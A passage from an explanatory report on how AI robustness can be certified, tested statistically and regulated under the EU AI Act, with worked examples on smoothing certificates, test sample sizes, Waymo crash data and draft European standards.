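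5. If *p* is above 0.5, certify the answer within an ℓ2 radius of *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the base classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of an X-ray "tuberculosis". The tester can then be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 0.9. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

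The formula assumes the worst possible behavior from the base classifier. If an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The probability of "tuberculosis" falls most when the boundary between it and the other answers is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*). In the example, the probability is still 61% after a move of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 0.64, where "tuberculosis" could lose its majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

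This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier that a hospital might run once on each X-ray to save time. Because the guarantee relies on a random sample, it holds with a stated confidence. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a hospital that certifies 10,000 X-rays should allow for about ten false certificates.

### Certified accuracies from 2019 to 2026

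In 2019, smoothing was the only method that had produced certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reported these results:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64, spread evenly, lets each value change by less than half a grey level out of 255. Changing every value by 2 levels gives a distance of about 3, at which certified accuracy was 12%.

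The best recent figures from formal verification are for smaller images and use ℓ∞ limits, so they aren't comparable with the 2019 results. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that researchers trained specifically to be easy to certify, and call them state of the art. The most robust at each limit were:

| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
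|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 of 255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The last column shows how much the certified figure might understate robustness. In the first row, the true figure could be as high as 72.62% if every unsettled image is robust.

Proving robustness still means giving up a lot of accuracy. At the limit of 8 out of 255, the best certified network classifies only 57.19% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.27% for the RobustBench leader described earlier. Most buyers would sensibly choose the model without a proof, because the certified one would make far more mistakes on images nobody had attacked.

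### What the proof doesn't cover

A ball around an input is mathematically convenient, but it rarely matches the changes that occur when a product is in use. If a new scanner makes every pixel 10 grey levels brighter, a radiologist can still read the X-ray, but the image is outside every radius in the two tables above. Researchers can define more realistic regions, but these are often tiny. One competition set has 100 properties covering slight movements of a robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of them, for movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

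Robustness is harder to prove for text because there is no natural distance between sentences. In another competition set, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and a small network classifies the lists. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The winner proved that the network's answer was correct throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample might not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording might fall outside the box.

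Local proofs also apply only to regions around chosen inputs. AESIA suggests more extensive local testing, which helps, but a new patient's X-ray will almost certainly be outside every region the provider has checked.

A proof about the model does not cover the sensors, other software and people around it. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues proved what the networks would advise for given readings, but left for later work whether aircraft that follow the advice would avoid each other. A faulty sensor could also supply a reading far from the true one.

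Finally, a stable answer can be wrong. A program that declared every patient healthy would be certified at any radius. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes on test images because testers know the right answers. Nobody knows the right answer for a new patient yet, so a certificate shown beside the result means only that small changes to the image wouldn't change the result. Doctors could easily mistake the certificate for evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

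### Small components and narrow properties

Supporters of formal methods can reply that most of these difficulties come from applying these methods to large image classifiers. They work much better on a small component whose inputs have a clear meaning. Nobody can specify all realistic X-rays, but an engineer can easily specify every situation in which another aircraft is beyond a certain distance and below a certain speed. A proof can then cover that whole region instead of small regions around recorded examples.

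Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with three networks that use a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical aircraft part will last. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters. The company wanted to check three kinds of property: that limited changes to the readings don't change the estimate too much, that the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change, and that readings in a given range always produce an estimate in the expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving that the property held in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. Maintenance engineers can judge whether these properties make sense, and each counterexample gives them a specific set of readings to investigate.

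Sometimes the best component to verify is ordinary software outside the network. For AESIA's insulin pump, a provider could try to prove that the network never requests an excessive dose. It could also add a few lines of code that cap every dose at the safe maximum, and prove that those lines work. The second proof is far easier and still holds when the provider retrains the network, although it can't show that a dose below the cap is right for the patient.

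## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Proofs cover only the inputs and properties that somebody has managed to specify. For everything else, a provider has to estimate from a limited number of tests how often its system will fail. Suppose a camera system should stop a factory saw whenever a hand comes near the blade, and it works in 100 tests out of 100. The measured failure rate is zero, but a system that fails once in every 50 approaches would have a 13% chance of the same perfect result. (The numbers for this saw are invented.)

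### Tests without a failure

To claim a failure rate below *p*, the provider needs enough tests that a worse system would probably have failed at least one of them.

1. A system with failure rate *p* passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
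4. Take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − *p*). This number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

For a small failure rate *p*, the number of tests needed is about 3 ÷ *p*, so claiming a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

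"95% confidence" means that a system at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. The probability that this saw meets the limit also depends on how likely that was before anyone tested it, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

A test that allows no failures can also reject systems that meet the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a saw that fails once in 2,000 approaches has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. To improve the odds, the provider can build a system that fails far less often than the limit allows, or plan a larger test that permits a few failures. These calculations don't determine which failure rate is acceptable.

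### Tests with failures

If *k* tests fail, *n* must be large enough that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures:

Σ *C*(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, adding the terms from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*

where *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Failures | Tests needed | Measured failure rate |
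|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 1 in 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 1 in 3,147 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 1 in 2,584 |
| 5 | 10,511 | 1 in 2,102 |

The provider has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, it gives the system a second chance to pass. A saw with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 approaches would then pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If engineers fix the cause of a failure, the provider has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier tests were on a different system.

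### Several groups and several claims

A system can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often for some people. Suppose the saw's users fall into ten groups, by characteristics such as skin tone and type of glove, and the provider divides 2,995 test approaches equally among them. Each group gets about 300 tests, which, even without a failure, only show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for every group, the provider needs 2,995 tests without a failure for each, or 29,950 in total.

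Making ten claims also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If every group's failure rate were exactly at the limit, each group would have a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of claims. Each group then needs ln(0.005) ÷ ln(0.999), or 5,296 failure-free tests, for a total of 52,960. With this correction, the provider can be 95% confident that all its claims are true, whichever groups pass.

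A provider can run fewer tests if it makes a claim only when all ten groups pass. In that case, 2,995 tests per group are enough, because a false claim would require a bad group to pass, and any bad group has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if there is a single failure in any group, the provider can make no claim about the other nine.

Testing a small group by random sampling takes many tests. If one approach in 100 involves a particular glove, testers would have to record about 299,500 ordinary approaches to get 2,995 with that glove. They would do better to recruit people who wear it.

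### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 30 workers each reach towards the blade 100 times, there are 3,000 tests, but a worker whose glove the camera fails to recognise may set off the same failure every time. In the extreme case, where all 100 of a worker's tests give the same result, each worker counts as one test, and 30 tests without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10.

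Testers must also draw their test cases from the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose the saw misses 5% of gloved hands and 0.01% of bare ones. When 1% of approaches involve gloves, it fails about 0.6 times in 1,000 and meets the limit. If the factory buys everyone gloves for the winter and the share rises to 30%, it fails about 15 times in 1,000. The original test result no longer applies, even though the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, these bounds don't cover attacks, in which someone deliberately picks inputs that fail.

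Finally, the system must stay the same. A model update can add a fault that no earlier test could have found, and it may not remove the fault it was meant to fix. In late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo updated its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining that fix in November 2026, after finding that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. A growing fleet and closer attention could explain part of this, and Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Even so, Waymo would have needed to test the update again before relying on it.

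### What ISO/IEC 24029-3 adds

Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series on the robustness of neural networks covers statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated the draft for comment in December 2025, and the vote had closed by ISO's update of 28 April 2026.

Several of its requirements address the assumptions above. Developers must set and justify thresholds no later than the development stage, then test perturbations both separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. They must consider whether new hardware or less precise arithmetic has changed the network's behaviour. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds again, more often where the risk is higher. If a network continues to learn, they must test each new version on both the old data distribution and the new one.

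The draft doesn't specify a sample size or a confidence level, and this is a serious gap. When a system is tested against a perturbation, it counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A saw that passes all of its 100 tests has a measured failure rate of zero, which is below any threshold, but 100 tests only rule out failure rates above about 3%. A provider can close the gap itself by comparing the highest failure rate its tests haven't ruled out with the threshold, and recording that rate in its compliance file.

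### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because developers would have to show that the programs fail independently. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion and finds that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps but not enough.

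Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars, apparently without drawing on either 1993 paper. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that they mention neither. Kalra and Paddock compared the cars with US drivers, whose rates in 2013 were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
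|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that the cars are safe enough.

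### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly by carrying passengers. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. These approximate counts follow from the reductions it publishes:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
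| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The mileage is more than enough for all three outcomes. Three crashes could be luck, but at 95% confidence the expected number for Waymo over that distance is below 7.8, far less than 58. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, and police records miss many human crashes. These weaknesses in the comparison would have to cause very large errors to explain the difference.

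*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test for deaths, and it reports fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways, motorcycles and old cars, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets.

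It isn't always obvious which deaths to count, either. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a crash in Dallas in which another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting one such death could add 160 million miles to the requirement.

The evidence is also limited for individual cities. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but that sample was also small.

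A low average failure rate also does not rule out a fault in unusual conditions. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

Waymo combines miles from all its software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few for each. The result therefore describes the fleet's history rather than the version now on the road. The safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match human drivers. Waymo's growth has made that estimate out of date, but the calculation still assumes, as Koopman objected, that no update ever adds a defect.

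Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that test driving alone can't show that autonomous cars are safe before they are released to the public, also still holds. Waymo's evidence is strong, but most of it came from cars that were already carrying the public.

### Prior evidence

A provider rarely starts testing in complete ignorance. It may have proofs about some components or test results from an earlier version, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) works out how much testing such evidence can save. The method starts from a prior confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than a strict engineering goal *g*. It then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. To reach confidence *c* in a weaker limit *p*, the number of failure-free tests is

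*n* ≥ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) ÷ ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] ÷ ln[(1 − *g*) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

Here "confidence" does mean the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the saw's provider is 90% sure before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. The provider needs 830 tests instead of 2,995. If it is only 50% sure before testing, it needs 3,270, so weak prior evidence doesn't reduce the number of tests.

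Under this method, one failure raises the requirement from 830 tests to about 7,660 if the provider thinks the true failure rate could be as low as 1 in a million. These numbers also depend on the 90% figure, and a provider that takes that figure from an earlier version's record has to assume that the update did not make the system less reliable.

### Simulation and accelerated testing

Simulation lowers the cost of testing and can recreate crashes that would be too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in each driver's place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

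This is good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid many of the mistakes that kill people. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash that a computer might cause. The simulator also has to reproduce the sensors and the other road users accurately. If sawdust on the lens causes the saw's real failures and the simulator doesn't model sawdust, even a billion simulated tests will miss them.

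Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely. Suppose the saw's camera fails only in poor light, which affects 1% of approaches. With 299 failure-free tests in poor light, the provider can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 there, and therefore 1 in 10,000 overall. Ordinary sampling would take 29,956 failure-free tests to show the same. The overall figure holds only if the system practically never fails in good light and poor light affects no more than 1% of approaches. If poor light actually affects 5%, the same 299 tests rule out only an overall rate of 1 in 2,000.

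ISO's draft includes a more elaborate version, called multi-level splitting. Software generates random variations of an input, keeps those closest to making the network fail, generates new variations around them, and repeats. If one variation in ten reaches the next level in each of six rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 variations per round, this takes 6,000 runs instead of 3 million.

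The estimate depends on the range of variations the tester chose, and the draft warns that statistical methods of this kind are "not sound", meaning they give no guarantee. They also work best when the search can follow near misses towards failures. If a single odd reflection blinds the camera but similar reflections cause no trouble, the search has no near misses to follow and will probably not find the failure.

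## How robust is robust enough, and who decides

The maker of a factory saw can run enough tests to show that its camera misses a hand in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, but testing can't establish whether that rate is low enough. Three articles of the AI Act address that question, and their wording isn't obviously consistent.

### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", and Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain. Nolte and colleagues reconcile these provisions, with the help of Article 8, in six steps:

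1. "Appropriate" is a general principle that covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together.
2. Paragraph 4 contains the more specific rule for robustness, and a specific rule fills in a general one.
3. For robustness, therefore, "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible".
4. Under Article 8, what counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.
5. Article 9 lets the provider balance robustness against the Act's other requirements and doesn't expect it to remove every risk.
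6. Risk management is continuous, so the provider must review the level regularly.

They conclude that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks, since paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" against attackers, with defences appropriate to the circumstances and risks. They suggest the difference exists because a provider has more control over faults and errors than over what attackers do.

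Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. If legislators wanted as much robustness as possible, "appropriate" would add nothing, and it would have to mean something stricter for robustness than for cybersecurity in the same sentence. A lawyer could just as well argue that paragraph 4 requires providers to increase resilience and paragraph 1 limits how far they must go. "As resilient as possible" might even be the weaker phrase, because it excuses a provider that has done its best, just as telling staff to be as punctual as possible demands less than telling them to be punctual.

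The point about control is also doubtful, because a provider of X-ray software chooses how to defend its model against manipulated images but not which scanner a hospital buys.

Steps 4 and 5 matter more in practice because they replace an impossible demand for maximum resilience with two conditions that a provider can check. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the provider must have taken the feasible measures that don't do more harm elsewhere. Article 9(5) supports this reading, since it requires providers to design systems so that risks are eliminated or reduced as far as "technically feasible".

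Suppose everyone agrees that a saw may fail to detect 1 hand in 1,000. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) The provider's saw misses 1 in 2,000, and a second camera costing €40 would cut that to 1 in 20,000. The risk is already acceptable, but the provider should still fit the camera because it is feasible. If even the best available technology missed 1 in 500, the provider couldn't sell the saw for this purpose.

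Even on this reading, Article 15 has no rule about when an improvement is too expensive, and the second camera might cost €40 or €40,000. British workplace safety law has long had such a rule. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and courts ask whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A European standard could adopt a similar test. Without one, each provider will decide for itself whether an expensive improvement counts as "possible".

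### Whether robustness costs accuracy

The required level of robustness may also affect how accurate a system can be. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether robustness and accuracy conflict, and they leave the question open.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known argument that robustness and accuracy conflict. They proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for an artificial kind of data, which can be pictured as a set of X-rays. Each image has one clear sign that agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 faint features, each barely better than a guess but very accurate when the program averages them.

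- A program that uses only the clear sign is right 95% of the time. A small change to the image can't hide the sign, so it is also right 95% of the time under attack.
- With suitable numbers (an average signal of 0.03 in each faint feature and random variation of 1), a program that averages the faint features is right 99.9% of the time.
- An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 makes a sick patient's features look exactly like a healthy patient's. The second program is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

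No clever combination of the two avoids the problem. A program can exceed 95% accuracy only by trusting the faint features when they contradict the clear sign, and the attacker can create such a contradiction in any image. If the program is wrong on a share *δ* (delta) of ordinary images, and the clear sign is right with probability *p*, its accuracy under attack is at most

*δp* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With 1% errors and *p* = 0.95, that is 0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19%.

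Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections don't look like this. They found that any two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes differ by more than 50 steps out of 255 in at least one colour value. The usual attack can change each value by at most 8 steps. An attacker therefore can't alter two photographs from different classes so that they become the same image, which means a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier for those photographs is possible. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

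Both results can be true, because Tsipras and colleagues showed that some data force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, while Yang and colleagues showed that a popular test set does not. But a perfect classifier can exist without anyone knowing how to train it. The gap between images of different classes may also close as more images are added to the collection.

Later results suggest that the trade-off is real but has become less severe over time. TRADES, a well-known defence from 2019, correctly classified 84.92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 53.08% under the standard attack. The RobustBench leader described earlier scored about 8 points higher on ordinary images and about 18 points higher under attack, though robust models still trail ordinary ones in accuracy.

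For a provider that has to choose today, the trade-off might look like this:

| Version of the X-ray program | Cases found in ordinary images | Cases found under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 15% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 62% |

A standard that required a program to find 60% of cases under attack would force the provider to sell version C, which misses 12 more cases in every 100 than version A when nobody attacks. If an attacker manipulates a share *q* of the images, version A finds 92 − 77*q* cases in every 100 and version B finds 88 − 38*q*. Version A finds the most cases when *q* is below about 10%, B when it is between about 10% and 40%, and C when it is higher. The right level of robustness therefore depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody can learn by testing the program.

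Most of the evidence for a trade-off between robustness and accuracy concerns attacks. The Act, unusually, puts these under cybersecurity, where the measures need only be appropriate. Paragraph 4 covers accidents, where Taori and colleagues found that more accurate image models also tended to do better on new data. "As resilient as possible" therefore applies mainly where greater resilience is less likely to reduce accuracy. Legislators probably didn't plan this, but it makes the strict reading of paragraph 4 easier to accept.

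### Three ways to set the level

A standard can state a number, prescribe a process for choosing one, or require a comparison with existing practice.

Aviation has the best-known numbers. European certification rules for large aeroplanes contain the limit mentioned earlier, of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They also limit hazardous failures to one in 10 million hours and major ones to one in 100,000. The guidance to those rules explains where the strictest figure came from:

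1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident in every million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, or one in every 10 million hours.
3. A new design should do no worse than this in total.
4. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each may occur once in a billion hours.

The figure of 100 was an assumption, and "no worse than before" was a value judgement. The number has lasted because engineers agreed on how to classify the harm and what to count, and because they had records of how often physical parts fail.

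Aviation doesn't apply these probabilities to errors in software, the component most like an AI model, because no feasible amount of testing could show that such errors are so rare. Instead, developers follow a more demanding process when an error would have worse consequences. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first detailed proposals on AI trustworthiness to consultation in November 2025. The proposals also focus on process, concentrating on how developers define the operating domain, manage data, train the model and verify the result.

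A process for setting the tolerance has the advantage of fitting any product. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the tolerance should depend on the context and be stricter where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. But two honest providers can follow the same process and arrive at tolerances of 1 and 6 points, and a dishonest provider can choose whatever tolerance its product already meets.

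A comparison gives the provider less freedom. If radiologists find 85% of tuberculosis cases with a hospital's old scanner and 82% with the new one, a program that loses more than three percentage points copes with the change worse than they do. Article 8's "state of the art" also suggests a comparison with other products. If most competing programs lose two points, a provider whose program loses six will struggle to call it "as resilient as possible". Customers should be able to make that comparison, because Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system.

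Existing practice can be poor, though, and matching it continues the same failings. A program can also match the radiologists' average performance while missing patients they would have found. For a new task, such as ranking 10,000 CVs overnight, there may be no existing practice to compare with.

Combining the methods seems best: a standard could fix the permitted harm and let each provider calculate its own tolerance. Suppose it allowed one additional missed case per 1,000 patients. If *h* is the permitted number of additional missed cases per patient and *d* is the share of patients with the disease, the largest permitted loss in the share of cases found is

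*τ* = *h* ÷ *d*

If a new scanner is allowed to cause at most one extra missed case of tuberculosis per 1,000 patients, the tolerated loss of sensitivity depends on how common the disease is. At a clinic where 50 in 1,000 patients have it, the tolerance is 0.001 ÷ 0.05, or two percentage points. At a screening service where 5 in 1,000 have it, the tolerance is 20 points, and one in five patients with the disease could go undetected because of the scanner. Few people would accept that, so the rule would also need a fixed upper limit. The calculation makes the tolerance consistent, but somebody still has to choose the permitted harm and the upper limit.

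### Where the European standards stand in December 2026

EN 18286 is still the only standard written for the AI Act that gives a presumption of conformity, and CEN-CENELEC link it to Article 17, on quality management, rather than to Article 15.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft standard failed its public enquiry in January. Too few national members voted for it, and those in favour represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the committee had to revise the text before publication.

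An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also covers management systems for AI, but the European Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity.

These are the other main drafts that bear on the level of robustness, along with the related parts of the "AI trustworthiness framework", numbered 18229:

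| Draft | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to national members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency; formerly accuracy and robustness | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft edition of September 2026 |
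| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | New project, begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project, begun on 4 August 2026 |

CEN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) may matter more than the robustness standard for the required level of robustness. According to ETUC, it contains methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. CEN's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), repeats the Act's wording that solutions should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so its scope does not specify what is appropriate.

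Work on the robustness standard has restarted. In February 2026, the committee was about to send the Commission the final working-group version of prEN 18229-2, a joint draft on accuracy and robustness. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard and listed no part on accuracy or robustness. The separate accuracy and robustness projects that DIN now lists followed in August. DIN's entry for part 2 still has the old title above a description of the transparency standard, so a provider could easily order the wrong document.

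The project listings don't include a reason for this change, but the dates fit two explanations. The committee may have wanted one part for each legal requirement. Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, which now each have their own part, and the Commission's request always listed accuracy and robustness separately. The committee may also have wanted to prevent a dispute about robustness from delaying the part on accuracy.

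Alternatively, the joint draft may not have been good enough. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission had decided to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. The Commission had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with the standards' structure and scope. Reorganisation explains the new numbers, but not why work on accuracy and robustness restarted as new projects months after the joint text was supposedly final. A problem with the content therefore seems likely, though this is an inference from the dates.

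The delay leaves little time before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment software on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 became applicable about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, the enquiry on robustness would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the standard to be usable by then. If the enquiry lasts two months, like the one on cybersecurity, the draft has to pass the Commission's assessment by mid-January, which is possible only if much of the old joint text is kept.

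As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might issue guidance in the meantime, which would help providers understand what the authorities expect but wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

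### One standard for everyone, or one for each sector

The committee is writing horizontal standards, which apply to every sector. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific provisions only when strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider meeting both aims hardly feasible.

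There are good practical arguments for general standards. The committee has struggled to finish about ten documents on time, and separate sets for recruitment, education, border control and medical devices would need many more experts. A company that sells the same language technology to schools and employers benefits from one vocabulary and one file of evidence. General standards also cover products nobody has thought of yet, which sector standards may leave without any rules.

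For robustness, however, the result depends on details that a general standard leaves out. For example, a change of scanner matters for a system that reads X-rays, while a change of page layout matters for one that reads CVs. Tamponi and colleagues add that existing work on robustness standards deals almost exclusively with neural networks and treats them as one uniform group. That work is of little help to a provider whose product uses decision trees.

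The Commission's criteria also make a very general standard hard to approve. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A clause requiring providers to "select suitable perturbations and an appropriate tolerance" would fail the first criterion. But the Commission's request lets standards offer a range of options. The committee could satisfy both the checklist and the request by fixing the rule for choosing among the options. For example, it could require a provider to test every change in equipment that its customers have made in the past three years.

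Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system:

1. A horizontal standard fixes the terms, the principles and the minimum evidence every provider must produce.
2. Domain standards contain the lists of perturbations described earlier, arranged by stage of development and use.
3. The European standards organisations maintain the shared repository, which also records good practice.
4. The repository also points providers to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

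The repository is meant to keep benchmarks current, because they can become obsolete within months and a standard takes years to develop. But the repository itself would give no presumption of conformity, and Tamponi and colleagues describe the providers' contributions as purely informative. If a cited standard required providers to follow whatever the repository currently recommended, the standard's legal effect could change without any new assessment by the Commission. Without that requirement, providers would have less reason to use the repository.

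The proposal also doesn't set tolerances yet. With better lists of perturbations, two X-ray companies would test the same things, but they could still choose different pass marks. The layered approach is still the better direction, and it can be introduced one domain at a time. Medical imaging would be a sensible first domain, because hospitals already record diagnoses that researchers can use to check a program's answers, and medical regulators already know the products. Recruitment would be harder, because employers have no record of how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

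### Whether a private committee should decide

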